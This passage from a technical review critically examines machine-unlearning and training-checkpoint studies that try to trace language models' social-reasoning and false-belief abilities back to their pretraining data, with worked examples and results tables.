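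UnTrac's results depend heavily on its settings. Its correlation on toxic language fell from 0.42 to −0.15 when Isonuma and Titov replaced the Adam optimiser with plain gradient ascent. They chose their settings by looking at results on the toxic-language test, so the figures for the other two tests are fairer. Someone with no retrained models for comparison could choose the wrong settings without knowing it.

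Isonuma and Titov also tested whether unlearning can separate the effect of a shared task from that of a shared answer format. This matters here because manuals and legal notices may support SocialIQA through its lettered options. In the test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to give the number after a given number, written in digits. They fine-tuned the model on four small datasets, which shared the test's task, its answer format, both or neither. Retraining showed that the task mattered and the format hardly did. UnTrac also ranked the two same-task datasets highest, but by a smaller margin. On a standardised scale, the gap between the dataset that shared only the task and the one that shared only the format was 1.76 with retraining and 0.92 with UnTrac. In a second set of tasks, it was 1.86 and 0.59. They conclude that the answer format affects their methods only slightly, but these gaps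 suggest a larger effect, which is a reason for caution with multiple-choice tests.

### Unlearning parts of a pretraining corpus

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, applied unlearning to a larger model, Llama-2-7B. They argue that influence functions treat training examples as independent and so may miss the sources of reasoning. Solving mathematics problems, for example, may require a system of connected concepts that may fail if one is missing. Unlearning a whole dataset can capture the joint effect of its examples.

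They unlearned 48 datasets, including books, encyclopaedia articles, research papers and code in fifteen programming languages. They took the text from RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus used to train the first Llama, because Llama-2's developer has not published that model's training data. Some of the text may therefore not have been used to train Llama-2.

The unlearning procedure, GRACE, alternates between gradient ascent on the target text and normal training on other text. It applies gradient ascent until the model gets worse at predicting other text, then trains normally until the model recovers, using 30,000 new examples each time.

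Zhao and colleagues tested GRACE by unlearning the mathematics articles in Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

| Wikipedia subject | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 | about 400% |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 94% |
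| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 | 23% |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 21% |
| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 | 15% |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 12% |
| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 | 8% |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 2% |

They describe the last four subjects as unaffected, but the rise for psychology is nearly as large as the rise for economics, which they count as affected. The damage shrinks gradually with distance from mathematics. So if unlearning text about literature lowers a SocialIQA score, part of the drop may come from damage to neighbouring subjects.

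Of the 48 datasets, books had the broadest effect when unlearned, with 16 abilities falling by more than the average. Code generation suffered more when the model unlearned solutions to algorithm problems than when it unlearned particular programming languages. Zhao and colleagues did not check such results by training a model from scratch, but left that to future work.

### Tracing one output in both directions

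UnTrac-Inv gives each dataset a single score. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to score individual training passages for a single piece of generated text. Its method, DABGO, trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the generated text less probable and the other to make it more probable. In both copies, it makes smaller changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the training data. Each passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

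Berdoz and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. To compare methods, they trained the original model for one more step on the three passages each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. On Wikipedia, the change was 101% of the original probability for DABGO, 83% with only the unlearning copy and 23% with only the other copy. It was 91% for the word-matching search BM25, 6% for TrackStar without its query-specific preconditioning and 4% for random passages.

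They also retrained the Gutenberg model without the 20, 50 or 100 passages their method ranked highest for each of four generated texts. This raised the loss on those texts more than removing the passages that other methods chose. Four texts are too few for a firm conclusion, but most work of this kind doesn't compare its results directly with retraining.

DABGO takes the absolute difference, which discards the sign, so a passage that made "suitcase" more likely in the banana story could rank as high as one that made "basket" more likely. Keeping the sign would be easy. Reducing the computation would be harder, because the method has to run both copies over the whole training corpus. DABGO also scores each passage separately, so it misses groups of passages that matter only together.

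### Normalised gradient difference

Matlin and colleagues used a method called NGDiff, short for normalised gradient difference, from Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*. It pursues two goals at every step, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on a retain set, a sample of text the model should still handle well. The obvious approach is to subtract the forget gradient from the retain gradient, but then the longer gradient dominates. NGDiff first scales each gradient to length 1:

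g = g_retain / ‖g_retain‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖.

It then takes an ordinary descent step, θ_new = θ − ηg.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with a retain gradient of (3, 4) and a forget gradient of (30, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 30, so the scaled gradients are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives g = (−0.4, 0.8).

For a small step, each loss changes by about −η times the dot product of its own gradient with g:

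- The retain loss changes by −η × (3 × −0.4 + 4 × 0.8) = −2η, so it falls.
- The forget loss changes by −η × (30 × −0.4 + 0 × 0.8) = +12η, so it rises.

With a step size of 0.01, the retain loss falls by 0.02 and the forget loss rises by 0.12. Without scaling, the difference would be (−27, 4). The retain loss would then change by −η × (−81 + 16) = +65η, so the model would get worse at the text it was supposed to keep.

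The same holds for other gradients. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the retain loss changes by −η‖g_retain‖(1 − c) and the forget loss by +η‖g_forget‖(1 − c). Since c is never more than 1, a small enough step cannot raise the retain loss or lower the forget loss. When the gradients point in the same direction, c is 1 and the model does not change.

In the example with 1, 2 and 6, scaling the gradients makes unlearning with small steps stop almost exactly at 1.5, the retrained value. The forget set is the 6 and the retain set is the 1 and 2. Above 1.5, the scaled gradients are +1 for the retain set and −1 for the forget set, so θ moves down. Below 1.5, both are −1 and their effects on θ cancel. We cannot expect the same result from a language model, because two gradients with billions of entries are hardly ever parallel and the retain set is a tiny sample of the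 remaining corpus.

The cancellation also affects how to read the results, because NGDiff protects whatever helps the model predict both the forget and retain sets. Matlin and colleagues drew 1,000 retain documents from each of the 23 topics they were not unlearning, and replaced them every 200 steps. Suppose novels and relationship forums both taught the model that people resent being ignored. While the model unlearned the novels, the forums in the retain set would keep teaching it this. Low damage would then mean that the novels were replaceable, but the model could still have first learned this from them.

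A step must also be small enough for these approximations to hold. Every ten steps, NGDiff measures the retain loss slightly ahead of and behind the current parameters, fits a parabola to the results, and chooses the step size that would reach the parabola's lowest point.

Bu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors, then used NGDiff to make them forget the answers about some of those authors. For Llama-2-7B, a score for reciting the forgotten answers fell from 1.00 to 0.002, while the score on the other authors fell from 1.00 to 0.72. Subtracting the unscaled gradients removed the answers about as well but reduced the score on the other authors to 0.32. The models had learned these specific facts recently, so the experiment does not show how well NGDiff isolates a broad ability learned in pretraining.

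### Low-rank adapters and the stopping rule

Matlin and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for unlearning instead of changing all 7 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes a weight matrix W to W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The adapters modified only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. After training, the team added BA to W and tested the resulting model.

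Adapters save memory and limit how much of the model can change. But an ability that depends mainly on layers without adapters may be hard to remove, so little damage to that ability could result from the adapter's limits.

The team used a rule devised by Zhao and colleagues to decide when to stop unlearning. The team cut each forget document into short pieces and shuffled them, which kept the words but removed the meaning carried by their order. For example, "Nathan left the garden before Noah moved the banana" might become "moved the banana Nathan left before Noah the garden". The team measured the original model's perplexity on the shuffled documents and stopped when the new model's perplexity on the intact documents reached that level. They also stopped if accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions fell below 90% of its original value, or after 5,000 steps.

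Zhao and colleagues intended the rule to approximate a model that had never been trained on the text, but it probably goes well past that point. A model trained without a particular story would still have learned English and other stories, so it would predict that story much better than shuffled words.

The MMLU limit could exaggerate how specific the damage to SocialIQA is. Two of the four main tests are parts of MMLU, so a run that badly damages them may end early, while no similar limit applies to SocialIQA. This would matter only if the limit ended many runs.

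The choice of documents also limits the test. The 2,000-document forget sets contained only documents of at least 512 tokens, but documents in Literature × Customer Support, the top bin for SocialIQA, average about 350 tokens, so most of them were probably too short to include. The team also unlearned by topic rather than by bin, so these runs test the influence map at a coarser level than that of its most striking result.

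### What each control rules out

A fall in SocialIQA accuracy after unlearning high-influence documents about literature has several possible explanations, and each comparison removes one of them.

Unlearning random documents from the same topic is the most informative comparison. If unlearning any documents about literature did the same damage, the influence scores would add nothing beyond the topic label. Matlin and colleagues therefore paired each high-influence set with a random set of the same size from the same topic. If unlearning the high-influence set does more damage, that is evidence that the scores identify documents that matter more. It doesn't show why they matter, since high-influence documents may also differ from random ones in length, style or answer format. A stricter control would match the random documents on those features.

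The second comparison uses random documents from the whole corpus. Unlearning is disruptive and may reduce accuracy somewhat whatever the forget set contains. Subtracting the drop in accuracy in this control leaves the drop due to the topic.

Tests of other abilities show whether the damage is specific. If scores on SocialIQA and a science exam fall by the same amount, the model has probably become worse at answering questions in general. This comparison assumes that unlearning lowers both scores equally easily, which may be false. A model can lose much of its confidence in the right answers on one test without changing any of them, while a small loss of confidence can change many answers on a test where the choices are close. Reporting the change in the right answer's probability alongside accuracy would help.

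### Suppression, side effects and stopping points

The most serious objection to unlearning as evidence is that the model may keep the ability and only stop using it. When the unlearning is done with an adapter, for example, subtracting BA from the unlearned model restores the original exactly. Results from Bu and colleagues also suggest that abilities can remain. After Llama-2-7B unlearned a set of news articles, its score for continuing them word for word fell from 0.56 to 0.04, but its score for answering questions about them fell only from 0.76 to 0.46. A model that had never read the articles would get some answers right too, so not all of the remaining score is retained knowledge. But becoming unable to recite a text is clearly not the same as losing what it taught, and Bu and colleagues warn that their method cannot guarantee complete removal.

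*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that uses step-by-step reasoning to reveal supposedly erased knowledge. A similar check for social reasoning would let the unlearned model reason before it answers. Another would train it briefly on text with no people in it, such as chemistry articles. If SocialIQA accuracy quickly returned to its old level, that would show that unlearning had not removed the ability. The June paper by Matlin and colleagues reports no test of this kind.

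If unlearning only suppresses an ability, that is a smaller problem for tracing than for safety or privacy, where the aim is to make knowledge unrecoverable. The experiment still shows that, in the trained model, making certain text harder to predict causes more interference with the ability than making other text harder to predict. It does not establish that the ability came from that text, because two skills can share parameters even when they were learned from different text.

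Unlearning may also damage language skills that every test requires. Bu and colleagues note that a model may have to lose general knowledge, such as rules of grammar, to forget a text. The retain set and the MMLU limit are meant to prevent this, but the limit allows a 10% fall, or about 7.5 percentage points on MMLU's social science questions. That is far more than the differences of a few points that Matlin and colleagues were trying to explain. The argument therefore depends on the controls, which should show the same general damage.

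They will do so only if unlearning goes equally far in both runs. Each forget set's stopping point depends on its own shuffled version, and a high-influence set may need more steps than a random one to reach it. The extra damage could then come from the extra training. Isonuma and Titov found that UnTrac gave stable results once it had run long enough, which is reassuring, although they unlearned a random sample of 10,000 examples from each dataset rather than a few hundred documents. Matlin and colleagues tested their models every 250 steps, so they could plot SocialIQA accuracy against perplexity on the forget set. If the high-influence documents did more damage at every level of forgetting, the choice of stopping point could not explain the difference.

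## What unlearning did to social reasoning

Matlin and colleagues ran their main unlearning test separately in each of the 24 topics. Within a topic, they made one copy of the base version of OLMo 3 7B unlearn the 200 documents with the highest influence scores for SocialIQA. They made a second copy unlearn random documents from the same topic, then compared the two copies' SocialIQA accuracy. They repeated each comparison with three random seeds, which fix chance events in training such as the order of the documents, for a total of 72 pairs of runs. They did the same for ARC-Challenge and the two MMLU tests, using the documents that ranked highest for each test.

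The table shows the median extra damage over the 72 pairs. Extra damage is how much more accuracy falls after unlearning the high-influence documents than after unlearning random ones. For example, if unlearning the high-influence documents lowers accuracy from 80.3% to 76.3% and unlearning random documents lowers it to 77.9%, the drops are 4.0 and 2.4 points, so the extra damage is 1.6 points.

| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra damage, in points | 95% interval | p-value, all pairs | p-value, topic averages |
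|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | +1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 | 0.00001 | 0.022 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | +0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 | 0.227 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | +0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 | 0.384 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Each p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much extra damage if influence ranking made no difference, adjusted for the eight tests in the table. Only SocialIQA gives a clear result. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-influence documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones, with a median difference of three of the test's 1,172 questions.

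The SocialIQA effect is also small. It amounts to 16 questions in every 1,000, or about 3% of the model's lead over guessing.

The p-value of 0.00001 overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if the 72 pairs were independent, when the three runs for each topic differ only in their seed. The last column gives the p-values after averaging those three runs, which leaves 24 differences. The SocialIQA result is still statistically significant, at 0.022. The average difference was 0.56 standard deviations above zero, so if the differences follow a bell curve, unlearning the high-influence documents did less damage than unlearning the random ones for about seven of the 24 topics.

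Neither p-value accounts for the random choice of documents within each topic, and the team did not measure how much a different draw would change the results.

### The size of the control and the missing short documents

The two accounts of the study differ on how many random documents the control contained. The June paper pairs each high-influence set with a random set of the same size, while HCAI-Lab's August page compares 200 influential documents with 1,000 random ones. Both give the same median of 1.6 points, so they almost certainly describe the same runs, and the August account is probably a correction.

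A larger control could bias the result in either direction. Unlearning 1,000 documents covers more varied text, which should do more damage. If so, the effect would have looked larger against a control of equal size. HCAI-Lab presents the size difference this way.

But a small forget set also means more repetition. If each training step uses 160 forget documents, as the published batch size suggests, then 500 steps would use each document 400 times in a set of 200, but only 80 times in a set of 1,000. Repeating the same few documents this often may disturb the model in ways unrelated to their influence on SocialIQA. Running the control again with 200 random documents would show whether this happened.

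It is also unclear which documents the high-influence sets contained. The June paper gives the 512-token minimum length only for the 2,000-document sets, so the 200-document sets may have had no minimum. That minimum would exclude most of Literature × Customer Support.

If the limit applied, we can learn almost nothing from the Literature runs about the map's most striking bin. If it didn't, that bin could easily have supplied most of the top 200 documents, because its average score was so high, even though it held about 4% of the Literature documents that the team scored. The Literature runs would then mainly compare one odd and possibly mislabelled bin with the rest of the topic.

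A direct test would unlearn documents from that bin alone, with no minimum document length, and compare the damage with that caused by unlearning other short Literature documents. This would take only a few runs. Matlin and colleagues leave unlearning by bin to future work.

### A test of ranking, not of Literature

Ai2 describes the experiment as a test of one category, literature, which it says was the most closely tied to the model's social reasoning. It reports that SocialIQA accuracy fell further when the team made the model unlearn the most influential literature documents than when it unlearned random ones. The paper's abstract also gives literature as its example.

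Literature contributes only three of the 72 pairs, as many as Transportation or Food & Dining. Without it, the median would hardly have moved. Each comparison also stays within one topic, so even a very large effect in Literature would not show that Literature matters more than any other topic. The result means that in a typical topic, the documents with the highest influence scores for SocialIQA matter more to it than random ones do.

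The unlearning result supports the ranking of individual documents, at least for SocialIQA. Matlin and colleagues considered the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, yet they chose these forget sets by ranking individual documents. The comparison did not use the bin averages that make up the influence map, which is the part of the study that attracts attention. On their project website, Matlin and colleagues say that unlearning validates regions of the corpus in aggregate and does not identify individual documents as causes. They are right about individual documents, since a set of 200 documents can matter without any one of them mattering. But this comparison cannot show that unlearning validates regions, because it did not test one region against another.

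In a separate set of runs, the team compared topics by having the model unlearn 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Unlearning Education & Jobs reduced accuracy the most on average, with drops of 2.7 points on SocialIQA, 2.6 on MMLU Social Sciences and 1.0 on each of the science tests. Unlearning Religion lowered accuracy on MMLU STEM the most, by 1.3 points. Unlearning Adult Content slightly raised the score on MMLU Social Sciences.

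Education & Jobs looks more like a topic that helps with answering test questions than a source of social reasoning. It covers teaching, training and certification, which could plausibly help with exams, and the damage from unlearning it was spread over all four tests. However, it ranked second, after Literature, among the topics that favour SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge on the influence map.

Even these differences between topics may mean little. In a control run, the model unlearned random documents from the whole corpus. On SocialIQA and both MMLU tests, the damage fell within the middle half of the 24 topic results or close to the top of that range. On ARC-Challenge it was above the range. Unlearning random text therefore did about as much harm as unlearning most single topics, so the team advises judging the largest topic effects against this control.

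### SocialIQA is easy to damage

One explanation for the main result is that SocialIQA scores fall more easily than the others. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment the team ran to find out why unlearning had so little effect on ARC-Challenge. They tried three versions of the test: the easy questions, the hard ones (ARC-Challenge itself) and both together. For each version, they built 25 forget sets, one per topic and one from the whole corpus, to lower the model's score on that version. The table shows the average drop in points.

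| Forget sets built to damage | Damage to that test | SocialIQA | MMLU STEM | MMLU Social Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.83 | 2.06 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.29 | 1.84 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Both together | 0.59 | 1.89 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The team concludes that the effect on ARC is close to zero under every definition and that the other tests were preserved. The second conclusion is fair for the two MMLU tests, but SocialIQA scores fell by about two points each time, more than the 1.6 points of extra damage in the main comparison. Unlearning documents chosen for their influence on hard science questions damaged performance on SocialIQA six times as much as performance on those questions.

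Close choices between SocialIQA's answers could contribute to this, and so could the stopping limit on MMLU accuracy. Whatever the reason, a clear effect on SocialIQA alone doesn't show that influence scores work only for social reasoning. The scores may be just as good for the other tests, whose accuracy barely moves regardless of what the model unlearns.

This fragility does not by itself explain the extra 1.6 points, since both scores in that comparison come from SocialIQA. But it allows an explanation that has nothing to do with people. High-influence documents may be unusual or repetitive, so that unlearning them disturbs the model more than unlearning random ones, and SocialIQA may be the only test sensitive enough to show the difference.

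To separate these explanations better, researchers could replace the random documents with the 200 documents in the same topic that rank highest for ARC-Challenge, make the model unlearn them, and test it on SocialIQA. If unlearning the documents ranked highest for SocialIQA still lowered SocialIQA performance more, the ranking scores would be identifying something specific to that test. This may not require new training, because the team made such forget sets for all four tests and HCAI-Lab lists the unlearned models for every condition and seed among its public files.

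### Does it help to target a topic?

Matlin and colleagues also asked whether sorting the corpus into topics gives better control over what the model loses. They measured this by selectivity, the drop on the intended test divided by the average change on the other three. If SocialIQA falls by 3 points and the others change by an average of 0.3, selectivity is 10. A value of 1 means the intended test falls no more than the others change on average. The formula ignores signs, so an improvement on another test lowers selectivity as much as an equal drop would.

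The team compared three ways of choosing about 200 documents to unlearn: the most influential documents from a single topic, the most influential documents from the whole corpus, and random documents from the single topic. They chose each topic from the influence map alone, without looking at the effects of unlearning it. This led them to choose Literature for SocialIQA and Industrial for the other three tests.

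| Intended test | Influential documents, one topic | Influential documents, any topic | Random documents, one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 8.63 | 14.37 | 11.58 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.11 | 1.34 | 0.03 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

For SocialIQA, choosing documents to unlearn by both topic and influence caused less selective damage than choosing them by influence alone or picking Literature documents at random. Restricting the forget set to one topic also made the damage less selective on both MMLU tests. The team excludes ARC-Challenge from this comparison because the damage to it was too close to zero for the selectivity ratio to be meaningful.

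The largest differences in the table are between rows. SocialIQA's selectivity is above 8 whichever documents the model unlearned, including random ones, while most of the other values are below 1. This would happen if SocialIQA were simply the easiest test to damage. Its own selectivity would rise, and the other tests' selectivity would fall because each is compared with three tests that include SocialIQA.

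Ratios like these are also unstable. With a 3-point fall on SocialIQA, an average change of 0.35 points on the other tests gives a selectivity of 8.6, and an average change of 0.21 gives 14.3. Those two averages differ by 0.14 points, which is less than two ARC-Challenge questions. So the ranking of the three methods for SocialIQA should not be given much weight either.

The team repeated the comparison in several ways and got conflicting results. For SocialIQA only, the next table gives the selectivity of targeting one topic divided by the selectivity of ignoring topics. Values above 1 mean that targeting was more selective. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

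| How the team chose the topic | Documents unlearned | Ratio for SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|
| From the map (the blind comparison above) | about 200 | 0.60 |
| From the map, averaged over seeds | 200 | 1.33 ± 0.44 |
| From the map, with the topic-free result estimated rather than measured | 2,000 | 1.99 |
| Best of three trial topics, one seed | about 2,000 | 1.43 |
| Best of three trial topics, averaged over seeds | 200 | 2.17 ± 0.61 |

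The first two rows show opposite results for nearly the same question, though the spread between seeds is wide enough to account for the difference. In the third row, the team predicted the effect of unlearning the topic-free set from a weighted average of single-topic runs, rather than unlearning the set itself. The last two rows come from a procedure that tries three promising topics and keeps the most selective one. If the team used the same runs to choose the topic and to report its score, these figures are too high, because choosing the best of three noisy results favours scores that are high by chance.

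The other tests provide little support for the method. With trial topics and 200-document sets, targeting helped for MMLU STEM (1.45) but did badly for MMLU Social Sciences (0.15). With the larger sets, it lost on both. Matlin and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed and SocialIQA the one favourable case. Even that case depends on the measure, because the SocialIQA ratio in the second row drops to 0.82 when the team accounts for the signs of the changes.

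### Hints, faux pas and false beliefs

The largest effect in the study was on ToMBench. The team made the model unlearn each of the 24 topics in turn, with three seeds, and subtracted the damage caused by a control run. They then pooled three kinds of question. In the first, the model has to work out what a speaker is hinting at. In the second, it has to judge whether somebody has committed a faux pas, such as mocking a friend's new curtains without knowing that the friend chose them. The third uses "strange stories", in which people say things they don't literally mean, such as white lies.

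Unlearning Social Life lowered accuracy on these questions by 24.4 points more than the control (95% interval 10.8 to 38.0). Unlearning Science & Technology lowered it by 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Unlearning Social Life had no detectable effect on first-order false-belief questions, like the one about Nathan and the banana.

The pattern makes sense because text about friends and relationships is full of remarks that hurt or embarrass people or mean more than their literal wording, while the banana question only requires keeping track of who was in the garden. If the result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that judgements about beliefs and judgements about what people mean depend on different training text. It also comes from comparing one topic with another, unlike the main SocialIQA result.

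The fall is hard to state as a single number because its size depends on the scoring rule. The figure of 24.4 points uses unconditional accuracy, but on the measure that the team treats as primary, the fall was only 12.3 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 20.8. The two measures probably differ in how they adjust for answers that are long or likely to be chosen whatever the question.

The intervals are also too narrow because they treat nine results as independent. The results come from only three unlearned models, one per seed, each tested on the same three kinds of question. Accuracy fell in eight of the nine results, and the team's p-value of 0.039 would be correct if all nine were independent. With only three independent results, the p-value would be 0.25 even if accuracy fell in all three. However, the effect remained when the team left out each kind of question in turn, so no single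 kind produced it.

The choice of topic also matters, because unlearning Social Life did the most damage of the 24 topics. If unlearning had no topic-specific effect, a given topic would have about a 2% chance of at least eight falls in nine, but the chance of at least one of the 24 reaching that count would be about 38%. One could reply that Social Life was the obvious candidate from the start, and that the size of the effect matters more than the count of falls. The damage was 4.4 standard deviations from the average topic, and the most extreme of 24 topics would rarely be more than 3 away by chance. The size of the effect therefore seems enough to rule out ordinary noise as the whole explanation.

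The false-belief result is the weaker half of the contrast. Matlin and colleagues warn that the base model's scores on several parts of ToMBench are saturated, meaning too close to a limit to show much change. If false belief is one of those parts, the score might have stayed the same even though unlearning weakened the ability. Finding an effect on one set of questions and none on another also does not show that the two effects differ. A proper test would compare the two drops in score directly, using false-belief questions that the model answers well but not perfectly.

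### High influence, little damage

Across the 24 topics, the rank correlation between influence on ToMBench and damage from unlearning was about zero. Social Life ranked first for damage but only in the middle for influence, so no one would have picked it out from the influence map. The team therefore bases its claim about ToMBench on unlearning alone and does not say that the two methods agree.

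The same thing happened with the exam questions. Industrial × Documentation is the most supportive bin for ARC-Challenge and both MMLU tests, but unlearning Industrial documents did little damage to MMLU performance. Across the 2,000-document sets, influence and damage were most clearly associated for MMLU Social Sciences, even though unlearning high-influence documents had done no more damage on that test than unlearning random ones.

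The influence map and the unlearning runs may disagree on ToMBench partly because they cover different questions. The map averages all 2,860 questions, whereas the damage from unlearning is in questions about hints, faux pas and strange stories. A map for those three kinds alone might place Social Life much higher, and the team could make one from the stored gradients with little compute. The influence scores also use the Instruct model's gradients on the questions, while the unlearning runs change and test the base model.

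A deeper reason may be that some text is easier to replace. Manuals about industrial equipment may push the model towards right answers in exams, but the manuals about health, food and transport in the retain set probably do the same. Text about relationships may have fewer substitutes, and influence scores don't measure how replaceable a text is.

If that is right, neither ranking is simply wrong, and the damage ranking is the better guide to what a model would lose if a category disappeared. But because the rankings disagree, unlearning has not validated the influence map at the level of topics, the level at which most readers will use it.

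### The same test on two other models

When Matlin and colleagues repeated the test on Comma v0.1 and DCLM-Baseline-7B, unlearning was selective in both models, although their influence maps differed. This suggests that the procedure transfers between models better than the list of helpful text does. This is consistent with the main result for OLMo 3, which depends on ranking documents within topics and hardly at all on any one topic.

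If SocialIQA is also the easiest test to damage in the Comma and DCLM-Baseline replications, a selective effect on it could reflect either the influence of the unlearned text or the sensitivity of the test. The most useful figure for distinguishing these explanations in each model would be the damage to SocialIQA from unlearning documents that rank highest for something else.

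## Evidence from training checkpoints and from added training

Influence scores and unlearning both start from a finished model. Two other designs study training itself, without scoring documents. In one, researchers test checkpoints saved during training to see when an ability appears and what comes before it. In the other, they train a model further on text whose content they know and see what changes.

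### What the word "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models on 16 versions of each of 12 false-belief stories, 192 in total. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed either sees her do it or doesn't. The last sentence begins either "Ed goes to get the keys from the" or "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and the model's answer is the place to which it assigns the higher probability. The remaining versions vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model can't do well by always choosing the first or last place mentioned.

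Without the versions in which Ed watches the move, a model could get every question right by always naming the old location. That model would get every question wrong in the versions where he watches.

The table shows how often each of the four sizes of OLMo 2, the family before OLMo 3, chose the old location at the end of pretraining. These rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures. The old location is the right answer in the first two columns of results and the wrong one in the last two.

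| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 0% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 25% | 65% |

The smallest model chose the old location about a quarter of the time, whatever Ed saw and whichever verb the sentence used. The verb had a large effect on the 13-billion-parameter model. With "thinks", it chose the old location 94% of the time when Ed had not seen the keys move, but also 81% of the time when he had, so the 94% is weaker evidence that it tracks beliefs than it looks. What Ed saw changed its answers by only 13 percentage points with "thinks", compared with 44 points without it. The largest model has a similar but smaller gap (33 points against 58), some of which may be a ceiling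 effect, because a score of 98% has almost no room to rise.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people who had each read one of these passages. The word "thinks" also biased people towards naming the old location, and the size of the effect was near the middle of the range for the models. But what the character had seen affected people much more than it affected any model. People answered 83% of the questions correctly, and the best models answered 74.5% correctly.

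Ordinary usage may explain why a model would associate "thinks" with mistakes. Someone who knows that the keys are in the hall would usually say that Ed "knows" they are there. Saying that he "thinks" so suggests that the speaker is unsure or knows Ed is wrong. If "thinks" often introduces doubtful or false statements in the training text, a model can learn that association. Trott and colleagues conclude that word statistics could in principle explain the human bias, but that the models' statistics don't explain how well people keep track of what a character saw.

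The association with "thinks" cannot explain everything the models do. Without that word, the largest OLMo 2 model still chose the old location 83% of the time when Ed missed the move and 25% when he saw it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the association sometimes helps and sometimes hinders whatever social reasoning the model does.

This complicates tracing, because a text could get a high influence score without helping the model work out who saw what. For example, a forum post that says "My brother thinks the shop closes at six, but it closes at five" could raise the probability of the right answer to a false-belief question that contains "thinks". Researchers could check for this by tracing all four kinds of question in the table separately. Text that helps with belief tracking should raise the probability of the old location when Ed missed the move and of the new one when he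 saw it.

### When false-belief answers appear

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested 50 checkpoints from the pretraining of each OLMo 2 model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80% on a broad test of English grammar within its first 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief stories. Its grammar score then stayed steady, while its false-belief score kept fluctuating. The paper's main text gives different figures for this delay, but grammar comes much earlier in both sets of figures.

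The opposite effects of "thinks" on the two kinds of story developed during pretraining, so the later training that produces a chatbot did not create them. Memorised answers are also unlikely to have caused them. The team found links to the test's online archive in the web crawl that supplied much of the data, but the crawler had saved those pages without the stories. The training data may still have included many other stories in the same format, which is common in writing about psychology.

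A second checkpoint study compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on about a tenth as much text. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on the same stories, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model despite its much longer training. They conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text. But the two families also trained on different text, so the comparison can't show that the amount of text alone explains Pythia's results.

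Late in the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy suddenly rose on stories where the character missed the move and the question didn't use "thinks". At about the same time, it suddenly fell on stories where the character saw the move and the question used "thinks". In both cases the model had become more likely to name the old location, which is the right answer only if the character missed the move. A rising false-belief score is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless the score for characters who saw the move doesn't fall.

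Rivière and colleagues also tested the model on the plain facts of each story. It learned to identify where the object was at the start and at the end before it did well on false beliefs, as one would expect if belief tracking builds on fact tracking. But it never learned to identify the character who first placed the object, and consistently chose the one who moved it later. This is odd, because the false-belief question is about that first character, and answering it requires knowing which of the two did what.

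The clearest sign of a learned association came from questions about the person who moved the object. In one story, Marta moves some wine from the garage to the fridge while David is out, so she knows where it is. Yet in stories like this one, when the last sentence began "Marta thinks", the finished 13-billion-parameter model tended to favour the old location. This preference was also stronger when the other character had a false belief, as though the model had mixed up the two characters.

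### Adding and subtracting "thinks" inside the model

These results are correlations between wording and answers. To test for a cause, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct directly, a technique called steering:

1. They ran the model on pairs of stories that differed only in the last sentence, one with "thinks" and one with an action such as "goes to get".
2. They subtracted the activations at the last token of the second story from those of the first. The average difference is a direction they call the think vector.
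3. They added this vector to the activations for a new story, or subtracted it, and recorded the model's answer. For each of the 12 stories, they built the vector from the other 11, so that it couldn't carry information about the story being tested.

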